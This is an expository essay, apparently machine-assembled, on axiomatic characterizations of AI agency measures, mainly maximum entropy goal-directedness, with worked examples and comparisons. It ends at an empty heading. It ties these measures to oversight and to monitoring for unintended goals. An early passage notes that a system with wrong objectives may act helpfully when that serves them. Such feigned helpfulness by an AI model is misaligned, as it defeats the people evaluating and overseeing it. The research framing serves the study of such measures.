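# What axiomatic characterization can and cannot settle about measures of AI agency

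## Measures of agency and the idea of a characterization theorem

In AI research, agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Some accounts also require learning, others autonomy or a memory that stays coherent over time. Researchers most often try to measure one part of agency, goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. A measure of agency, or index, is a rule that assigns one number to each system in a stated domain. Several measures exist, and their inventors often defend them by listing properties a good measure should have and showing that theirs has them.

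Economists who measure inequality and mathematicians who measure information have worked with such lists of desirable properties for longer, and they also try to prove that only one measure, or one family of measures, has every property on the list. Such a result is called a characterization theorem. It is much stronger than a proof that a measure has the listed properties, but a defence that establishes only the weaker claim can easily be mistaken for one that establishes the stronger.

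### Why anyone wants a number

One reason is regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a system's degree of autonomy should help decide how much oversight it gets. A program that executes a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need safety verification and monitoring. Without gradations of autonomy, a regulator has to apply the same standard to both, which either burdens the first or leaves dangerous gaps in oversight of the second. AI agents have no standard scale comparable to the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation for cars.

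Developers also want to use measures of agency to detect goals that nobody intended. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe monitoring for such goals as a key aim of alignment research, though they doubt that current methods can do it. Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for these measures. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good performance becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives.

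Nobody can check whether a proposed measure of agency gives the right number, because there is no set of systems whose true degree of agency everyone accepts. The maker of a new thermometer, by contrast, can test it in melting ice. People also disagree about what agency is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science. Under the oldest, from 1995, anything that one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them is an agent, and that seems to include a thermostat. One from 2023 requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find the same disagreement between companies. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own processes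 and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent sort agency into five dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, and the two lists only partly overlap.

Some researchers think no standard measure of agency will be found. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any judgment of whether a system has agency depends on prior commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and that these commitments are arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

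People who cannot agree on how agentic a given system is may still agree on some desiderata, which are properties they want a measure to have, such as giving the lowest score to a system that acts at random. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) argue for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) by proving that it satisfies several desiderata. MEG measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

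### The basic vocabulary

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse as their running example, which can illustrate most of the terms. The mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds a piece of cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which side it is on.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. Here, it assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under the policy. For this mouse it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The uniformly random policy gives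 every available action the same probability. A mouse that follows it gets the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is 0, while a mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1.

Most tasks take more than one step, and the usual model for them is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, a mouse might be in a slippery corridor of five squares with cheese on the fifth. If it steps right from square 3, it reaches square 4 nine times in ten and otherwise stays where it was, however it got to square 3. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. A policy for this corridor lists the probabilities of stepping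 left and right on every square.

Entropy is Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ the formula is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

with natural logarithms here. The 0.8 mouse has an entropy of 0.50, the random mouse 0.69 (which is log 2), and the mouse that always goes for the cheese 0. For a policy with several decisions, one adds up the entropy of each decision, averaged over the situations in which it arises. When n options are equally likely, the formula reduces to log n.

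### What an axiomatic justification contains

An axiomatic characterization has four parts. The domain is the collection of objects the measure applies to, together with the information about them it may use. For example, a measure defined for policies in Markov decision processes with a known utility function does not apply, without modification, to a chatbot whose goal nobody has written down. The axioms are desiderata stated precisely enough to use in a proof. The theorem establishes which measures satisfy the axioms. The interpretation is the claim that the resulting number measures what its name suggests.

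The word "axiom" can mislead here. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) discuss voting rules, which researchers have studied axiomatically for decades. They point out that an axiom in logic is a property that is obviously true, while an axiom about voting is one that is obviously desirable. The argument for adopting an axiom of the second kind has to come from outside the mathematics.

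Endriss and Schmidtlein also suggest treating an axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. Imposing a second axiom keeps only the rules that lie in both sets, and a third narrows the collection further. If nothing remains, the proof is an impossibility theorem. If one measure remains, or a family of measures that differ in some constant, the result is a characterization. The remaining measures may also include a trivial index, which satisfies every axiom but ignores the differences it was supposed to measure, such as one that gives every system a score of zero.

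Proving that a favoured measure has all the listed properties establishes that it belongs to the final set, but not how many other measures do.

Before any of this, the axioms should be checked for consistency and independence. They are consistent if at least one measure satisfies them all, so a single example is enough to prove it. They are independent if none of them follows from the rest. To prove this, one finds, for each axiom, a measure that violates it but satisfies the others. A dependent axiom doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it lengthens the list without adding a requirement. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, discusses conceptual as well as logical independence. Both matter, because two logically independent axioms can still draw on the same intuition. Endriss and Schmidtlein also relay his advice to start from the properties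 that matter rather than look for a neat set of axioms to fit a formula already chosen.

### A theorem small enough to prove

Suppose that an agent has n equally good options, and that someone wants a score f(n) for how much choice this is. The domain is the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take two axioms:

- More options give a strictly higher score.
- f(mn) = f(m) + f(n).

The second axiom covers independent choices. An agent that picks one of three routes and one of two speeds has six combinations, and the axiom requires the score for six options to equal the score for three plus the score for two.

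These axioms force f(n) = c log n for some positive constant c. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) credits the result to the mathematician Paul Erdős and gives a short proof, illustrated here with numbers. Since 1 × 1 = 1, f(1) = f(1) + f(1), so f(1) = 0 and f(2) must be positive. Applying the second axiom repeatedly gives f(nʳ) = r f(n). The number 3 lies between 2 and 2², so f(3) lies between f(2) and 2f(2). Higher powers narrow the range. For example, 3¹⁰ (59,049) lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536), so 10 f(3) lies between 15 f(2) and 16 f(2), and the ratio f(3)/f(2) lies between 1.5 and 1.6. Hundredth powers put it between 1.58 and 1.59. In general, r-th powers confine the ratio to an interval of width 1/r. The logarithm also satisfies both axioms, so log 3/log 2, which is about 1.585, lies in every one of these intervals. Since their widths shrink to zero, f(3)/f(2)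 must equal log 3/log 2. The same argument works for any n in place of 3.

The logarithm satisfies both axioms, so they are consistent. They are also independent. The plain count f(n) = n is increasing but breaks the second axiom, because f(6) = 6 while f(2) + f(3) = 5. Other scores satisfy the second axiom but break the first. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, so we can choose any score for each prime and the second axiom fixes the rest. Both Leinster and *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) make this point. With f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 1, for instance, four options score 10 and nine options score 2. There are infinitely many such scores, and the first axiom excludes them all by requiring that more options score higher.

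The remaining measures differ only in the constant c, which sets the unit. Requiring f(2) = 1 leaves only the logarithm to base 2. The word "strictly" matters because Leinster's version, which lets the score stay level as options increase, also allows c = 0, a trivial index.

If the second axiom is instead f(mn) = f(m)f(n), scores for independent choices multiply. The logarithm of such a score satisfies the original two axioms, so it equals c log n, and the score itself is n raised to the power c. The functions n, n² and √n all satisfy the new axioms, so c now changes more than the unit.

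| Options | log₂ n | n | n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Share of the score left when 64 options fall to 32 | 83% | 50% | 25% |

All three columns rank the rows identically, but they differ in the distances between them. Leinster gives an example, adapted from the botanist Lou Jost, of how much that can matter. An oil company plans work that will destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. No species lives on more than one island, and each island has a diversity equivalent to four equally common species, so the total falls from 64 to 32. Many ecologists measure diversity by entropy, which is a logarithm. The company's lawyers can therefore divide log 32 by log 64 and say that 83% of the diversity will survive. The environmentalists' lawyers can use the same ratio to say that 83% will be lost, because the half being destroyed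 also has entropy log 32. The sensible answer is 50%, and only the count column above gives it.

How much the choice of axiom matters depends on how the measure of agency is used. A regulator who only needs to know which of two systems scores higher can use any of the measures. But anyone who calls one system "half as agentic" as another, or averages scores across tasks, has chosen a particular measure. If system A has one option in one task and 64 in another, and system B has ten in both, then A scores higher when we average the number of options, 32.5 to 10, but B scores higher when we average log₂ of the number of options, 3.3 to 3.

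### How much an axiom excludes

Adding one mild-sounding requirement ruled out infinitely many bad scores, so it would help to know in advance how much an axiom excludes. Endriss and Schmidtlein define the strength of an axiom as the share of all conceivable rules that it excludes. Their example is Neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat the options alike. If every voter swaps two options on the ballot, the result must swap too. Three voters who each rank two options can produce eight different sets of ballots. If the rule must always name a single winner, there are 256 possible rules, of which 16 are neutral, so the strength is 0.9375. Endriss and Schmidtlein print this figure, but their model also allows ties, and with ties their formula gives 81 neutral rules out of 6,561 and a strength of about 0.988. Either way, an axiom that sounds like a minimal fairness requirement excludes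 more than nine in ten rules but still leaves at least 16.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to how strong an axiom is. Condorcet Consistency requires that if one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, it wins alone. This axiom excludes more voting rules than Neutrality when there are three options and an odd number of voters, but Neutrality excludes more when there are four options, even though Condorcet Consistency looks far more demanding.

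These shares make sense only because the number of voting rules is finite. Agency scores are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible measures, and taking a percentage of them requires further assumptions. A cruder comparison still works for agency measures. If every measure that satisfies one axiom also satisfies another, the first axiom is at least as strong as the second.

### What the equivalence is good for

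Suppose a theorem does single out one measure. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) gives a rather deflating account of what we gain from such a theorem. The paper discusses models of individual choice, where the standard theorems are equivalence results. For example, a person's choices over a finite set of alternatives fit the maximization of some utility function exactly when they are complete (the person can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). If the choices of 78% of people in a data set are compatible with utility maximization, then the choices of the same 78% are compatible with the two axioms, so restating the theory as axioms cannot make it fit the data any better.

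The axioms clarify what a model assumes and help persuade people to accept it. Gilboa and colleagues use the word "rhetoric" approvingly, to mean reasoning that a person would honestly accept and later use on others. Few people believe that they maximize a function, but many will grant that their choices are mostly transitive. Such arguments have the most influence when there is little evidence. Between 1948 and 1951, several leading economists, including Paul Samuelson, came to accept expected utility as the benchmark model of choice under risk, largely because of Leonard Savage's arguments from its axioms. Nobody could yet know how well the theory would perform. Agency measurement seems to be at about the same stage.

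A theory can also succeed without good axioms. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, did very well in its original narrow setting with only a sketch of an axiomatization. Axioms became important when economists needed to extend it to gambles with many outcomes. One natural extension could rank a gamble above a plainly better one, which was a good reason to adopt a different formula.

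Gilboa and colleagues explicitly set aside axioms for things like voting rules and the division of gains among partners. Axioms for agency measures belong in that group because they constrain the formula, whereas axioms of choice describe the behaviour under study. But whatever the subject, if a formula and a list of axioms are equivalent, any evidence against one counts equally against the other.

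A theorem can also yield a unique number that doesn't measure what it was meant to measure. Gilboa and colleagues retell an example from Robert Aumann about Savage's theory, which derives a person's degrees of belief from their choices between bets. In the example, a man satisfies all of Savage's axioms, so the theorem yields a unique set of probabilities for him. But if his wife's death would change how much everything else is worth to him, those probabilities are not what he believes. A measure of agency could likewise be unique but track something else, such as how many options a system has.

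## State what is measured and which properties are claimed: maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues base MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of what it is to have a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, one uses the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. In a typical chess position, this narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

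Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact, so whether a system has goals is not a matter of taste.

In one of Dennett's examples, anyone can predict the behaviour of a lectern by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everybody already knew it would do nothing, so the supposition adds no predictive power. A measure built on the intentional stance therefore needs a baseline prediction that predictions based on the goal must improve on.

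Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a supposed goal predicts behaviour than a uniformly random guess does. MEG's inventors sometimes treat goal-directedness as the whole of agency. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction.

### From behaviour to a score

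Before calculating anything, the analyst chooses a causal model, which is a set of variables and the influences between them. The mouse model has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The analyst also chooses in advance which variables to treat as decisions (here the move) and which as targets (here getting the cheese), and supposes a utility function that depends on the targets.

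A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents pursue goals with varying competence. If the model assumed perfect play, a mouse that wanted cheese but pursued it clumsily would appear to have no goal. For each attainable level of expected utility, from worst to best, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. They justify this choice by the principle of maximum entropy, which has its own axiomatic defence and recommends assuming nothing beyond the stated constraint, in this case the level of expected utility.

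For a single decision, these maximum entropy policies all have the same form. The probability of action d in situation s is

π*(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of taking d in s and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows the policy takes the best action more and more often. Negative values give policies that do worse than chance.

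Next, one checks each of these model policies against the observed behaviour. The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the system actually took, which is a standard measure of predictive accuracy in machine learning. MEG is the accuracy of the best model minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The maximum is over all the model policies π*, and the sum is over the system's decisions. Here n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E_π is the average over the behaviour of π, the policy under study.

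The uniform guess stands in for what everybody already knew about the lectern, but it is often a much weaker baseline than that knowledge. Suppose an analyst models the lectern as choosing between staying and moving, with a utility of +1 for staying. The lectern always stays, while a uniform guess would be right only half the time, so the lectern gets the highest possible score. The analyst can avoid this by not listing "move" as an available action, but then the analyst's judgment, rather than the formula, excludes the lectern.

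### The mouse's score

A model mouse that receives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The observed mouse does so with probability 0.8. The model matches this probability when e^2β = 4, so β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The difference is 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Other models do worse, with a difference of 0.17 for one that predicts 0.7 and 0.15 for one that predicts 0.9.

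So the published figure is correct, although the paper has a small labelling error. It marks the best model as the one with an expected utility of 0.8, but 0.8 is the probability of moving towards the cheese. The expected utility is 0.6.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Expected utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
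| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as the amount of evidence the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. For the 0.8 mouse, a typical move multiplies the odds for the goal-directed policy by about 1.2, and ten such moves multiply them by about 7.

### Several decisions in a row

In a Markov decision process, an early action affects what the agent can do later, so the model policies are harder to find. MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. It works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its immediate utility plus a "soft" maximum over the values of the next actions, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each next action.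 For positive β, unlike an ordinary maximum, this adds some value to an action that leaves several good continuations open, because a fairly random agent can benefit from all of them.

Only β remains to be found. The algorithm starts with some value, computes the model policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if it does worse. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global maximum. For a perfectly optimal policy the best β may be infinite, and the algorithm then approaches the right score but never reaches it.

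Two agents with the same expected utility have the same MEG. At β = 0 the model is the uniform policy and the score is zero. As β changes, the score changes at a rate equal to the observed expected utility minus the model's, so the two agents have the same score at every β. For example, a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left and gets it 60% of the time when it is on the right has an expected utility of 0.6, the same as the 0.8 mouse. Its MEG is therefore also 0.19, even though its behaviour is more regular (an entropy of 0.34 rather than 0.50). The extra regularity doesn't raise its MEG because the supposed goal doesn't explain it.

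In a fixed task with a known utility function, ranking better-than-random agents by MEG is the same as ranking them by performance. Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, later objected to this. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) list MEG among the approaches that equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in capability. Most of the language models they tested could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was the only task, but did much worse when it was one part of a larger task. Such a model has the ability but isn't using it, and a low MEG score doesn't distinguish this from lacking the ability.

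### When nobody knows the goal

Often the analyst has only a vague suspicion about a system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases they define MEG relative to a class of utility functions, as the highest score that any function in the class achieves. The class can consist of every possible utility function over a chosen target variable.

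For the mouse and the cheese, they count effectively three utility functions to try: one that gives cheese higher utility, one that gives no cheese higher utility, and one that gives both the same utility. Their definition gives the first two functions the same score, so it is enough to try one of them and the third.

In larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

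Another theorem concerns intermediate goals. If a decision can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target, when each score is the maximum over all utility functions. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week must score at least as high towards the variables tomorrow through which it affects that outcome. Someone monitoring the system therefore need not look arbitrarily far ahead. But a high score towards a variable can't establish that the system wants that variable for its own sake.

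### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square above its intended destination. Each step earns +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, they searched over utility functions given by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

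In one experiment, they measured policies that choose a random action some fraction of the time and the optimal action otherwise. In the other, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy for each goal size.

| Policy | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
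| Random 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Random 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More random policies scored lower on both versions, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the known-utility column. Larger goals also lowered the known-utility score, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to success at an easy task being weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. They summarize the score as decreasing as the task gets easier, but it rises slightly from three squares to four.

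In a simpler example, a mouse faces three doors and always picks the first. If only that door has cheese behind it, the mouse scores log 3, or 1.10. If the second door has cheese too, the best model gives each of those doors probability ½, and the same behaviour scores log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41. A narrower utility function that rewards only the cheese behind the first door would bring the score back to 1.10. Similarly, the optimal agent in CliffWorld headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well, and the unknown-utility score stayed high.

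Two results in the table call for caution. First, with a one-square goal, the unknown-utility score (34.3, give or take 2.6) is lower than the known-utility score. By definition, this can't happen if the network can represent the true reward, so the search probably missed the best function. Second, if both experiments used the same settings, acting at random a tenth of the time cut the known-utility score by 94%, from 37.8 to 2.4. The same change would cut the score of the mouse in the earlier example by only 29%, from 0.69 to 0.49. A drop in MEG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

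### The three properties

MacDermott and colleagues defend MEG by proving that it satisfies three desiderata.

**Rescaling.** MEG is the same for the utility functions U and aU + b, where a is any number except zero. Utility functions usually have no natural zero or unit, so the choice of scale shouldn't matter. For example, scoring the cheese as +1 and −1 or as 100 and 0 describes the same preferences. MEG stays the same because fixing the expected value of one function also fixes that of the other, so both produce the same set of model policies.

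A measure that inserted a utility function directly into the formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with β fixed at 1, would not have this property. MacDermott and colleagues report that doubling the utilities then changes the predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018, so that the mouse looks more goal-directed. Those figures fit the mouse that always goes for the cheese. For the 0.8 mouse, doubling also changes the accuracy, but makes it worse, from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below that of a uniform guess.

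However, the proposition is stronger than the usual argument about units justifies. Changing units means multiplying by a positive number. The argument gives no reason why the score should stay the same after multiplying by a negative number, which turns a love of cheese into an aversion to it.

**Bounds.** MEG is never below zero, because the uniform policy is always among the models and so the best model can't do worse than a uniform guess. A uniformly random policy scores exactly zero. The maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. These bounds reflect the idea that goal-directedness should be lowest when a system acts at random and highest when its actions are uniquely optimal. An optimal policy that isn't unique can score less than the maximum, as in the three doors case, where a perfect record at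 an easy task does so. The maximum grows with the size of the problem. For ten two-way decisions it is 6.9, ten times the maximum for one.

**Influence.** If a system's decisions have no causal path to the things the utility function depends on, MEG is zero. The motivation is that a system can't pursue what it can't affect. The property holds because every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, which doesn't improve on a uniform guess.

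Rajcic and Søgaard question whether this zero means what it seems to. They imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every behaviour in that grid scores zero, so zero is the maximum as well as the minimum. On their reading, all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This seems a fair objection to the wording, but it hardly undermines the measure, since a measure of evidence should be zero when no behaviour could provide any. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and say that whether the influence property covers this case depends on how one formalizes it. Even if the proposition does not cover this case, the definition gives a score of zero, because the uniform policy is the only model policy when both moves have the same utility.

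MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has these three properties. They neither prove nor say that it is the only measure that does.

### What its inventors concede

The worst possible policy scores as high as the best. The mouse that always runs from the cheese gets 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is presumably not doing so by chance. But they accept that one might prefer to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. They describe making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, which they left out for simplicity. The measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed a year later is negative for worse-than-random behaviour.

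The repaired version would violate two of the three properties as stated, because it could be negative and because reversing the utility function would reverse its sign. It would still be unaffected by a change of units, which is all the first motive requires. So the published properties rule out a sensible variant, and the stated motives don't justify ruling it out. It looks a little as though the properties were worded to fit the formula.

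The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. MEG may be misleadingly low if a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include. Any deterministic policy can get the maximum score towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Recording an outcome as yes or no rather than on a finer scale can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a system may still have goals when that evidence is lacking.

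Another limitation is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may only be correlated with the system's real goal there, and that correlation may fail elsewhere. Testing how the system responds to deliberate changes in its surroundings might distinguish the two goals, but MacDermott and colleagues leave that to future work. This difficulty extends beyond MEG. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and its real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour.

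In practice, computing MEG also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be intractable in large problems, and the largest published experiment used a 40-square grid and ran on a laptop. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the formalism assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that accounting for this makes the calculation intractable even for a problem that small.

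## Count the measures that satisfy the same properties

A proof that MEG has three good properties is a reason to prefer it to its rivals only if the rivals lack them. The simplest way to test this is to try to build another measure that has all three. This is easy to do with a formula that reinforcement learning researchers already use to compare scores across tasks.

### Normalized return

Normalized return is a policy's expected utility on a scale from random behaviour (0) to the best achievable (1). If u is the policy's expected utility, u₀ is that of the uniformly random policy and u_max is the highest that any policy achieves, the formula is

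(u − u₀) / (u_max − u₀).

Both *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), which trains large networks on many tasks at once, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use this formula. In one simulated robot task, random behaviour scores −70 and the optimal score is 3,942, so a return of 1,936 becomes 0.5. The "optimal" score in such benchmarks is often a target rather than the true maximum. In a set of humanoid robot tasks, the optimal scores are round numbers such as 700 and 800, and *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* calls them success scores. One can calculate the true maximum for a small Markov decision process.

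The formula needs two changes to match MEG. MEG rewards doing worse than chance as well as doing better, so a policy below chance should be compared with the worst achievable expected utility, u_min. MEG's maximum is also not 1 but the sum of log n over all the decisions, which we can call L. The adapted measure is

- L × (u − u₀) / (u_max − u₀) if the policy does at least as well as chance,
- L × (u₀ − u) / (u₀ − u_min) if it does worse,
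- 0 if every policy has the same expected utility.

The last line covers the only case in which a denominator could be zero. The random policy's expected utility is the unweighted average of the expected utilities of all deterministic policies, which can equal the highest or lowest of them only if they are all the same.

This measure has all three of MEG's properties. Adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change the score, because the formula uses only differences. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and multiplying by a negative number also swaps the best and worst policies, but neither changes the score. The score is always between 0 and L. It is 0 for the uniformly random policy and L for a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst. If the system's decisions can't affect the utility, every policy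 has the same expected utility, so the score is 0.

Yet the adapted measure differs from MEG. The mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has a normalized return of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42 on the adapted measure, compared with 0.19 on MEG.

Infinitely many other measures have the three properties. Any weighted average of the two measures does, and so does a version of normalized return that squares the fraction before multiplying by L. So does an index that gives L to a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy and 0 to everything else, even though it gives 0 both to a mouse that finds the cheese 99% of the time and to one that moves at random. Among mice that behave the same way whichever side the cheese is on, the three properties fix the scores of only three: the mouse that always finds the cheese, the one that never does, and the one that finds it half the time.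 Any other such mouse could have any score from 0 to 0.69.

The properties do exclude some serious candidates. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a blog post that compares several proposals, describes one by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It scores an outcome by the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least that well by default. If the default is a random move, getting the cheese has a probability of ½ and scores 1 bit, while missing it scores 0 because every outcome is at least that good. The 0.8 mouse averages 0.8 bits, but a random mouse averages 0.5 bits, which violates MEG's bounds because they require a random mouse to score 0.

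### Why they agree within one task

Within one task with a known utility function, MEG and normalized return both rank better-than-random policies by expected utility, so their rankings match. For Markov decision processes, a short calculation shows exactly how MEG depends on expected utility.

Let Q_t(s, d) be the value that soft value iteration gives action d in situation s at step t, and let V_t(s) be the soft maximum of these values, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_t(s, d)). The model policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ_t), so

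log π*(d | s) = β (Q_t(s, d) − V_t(s)).

The value Q_t is the immediate utility plus the expected value of the next situation, V_{t+1}. On average, then, the log probability at step t is β times the immediate utility, plus β times the next situation's value, minus β times the present one's. When we add up the steps, the value added at each step cancels the value subtracted at the next one. Nothing follows the last step, so only the total expected utility and the value of the starting situation remain:

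average log probability = βu − βE[V₁].

Gleave and Toyer (2022) carry out the same cancellation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they use it to fit a reward function to observed behaviour. To get MEG, we subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which is −L, and choose the best β:

MEG = L + max (βu − βE[V₁]).

The starting value V₁ depends on β and the task but not on the observed policy. For the 0.8 mouse, β is log 2, βu is 0.42, and βV₁ is log(2 + ½), or 0.92. The formula gives 0.69 + 0.42 − 0.92 = 0.19, as before.

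We still have to show that MEG rises with u when a policy does better than chance. For such a policy, accuracy increases as β moves up from 0, so the best β is positive. If a second policy has a higher expected utility and we keep the first policy's β, accuracy goes up by β times the difference in expected utility, and choosing a new β can only raise it further. For a single decision, *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) includes the related result that the model policy's own expected utility strictly increases with β, so a better performer gets a higher rationality parameter.

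MEG differs from expected utility in how it spaces scores. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that, among all policies with a given expected utility, the soft policy has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a default policy. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the default is uniform, MEG is exactly the soft policy's divergence from it. MEG then measures the least an agent must differ from random to perform as well as it does, while normalized return measures how much of the possible improvement over random the agent achieves.

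An experiment that only ranks better-than-random policies within one task therefore can't provide evidence for one measure over the other. MacDermott and colleagues did little more than this in one of their CliffWorld experiments, where they scored increasingly random policies against the same reward. The formula may explain the tiny rise at the end of their results. An agent that acts at random nine times in ten and otherwise heads along the cliff edge may do slightly worse than one that always acts at random, and under MEG, doing worse than chance counts as goal-directed.

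Their other experiment, which enlarged the goal, is more informative. All the policies were optimal, so normalized return would have given each the maximum score, but known-utility MEG was half as high for the largest goal as for the smallest.

### Where they disagree

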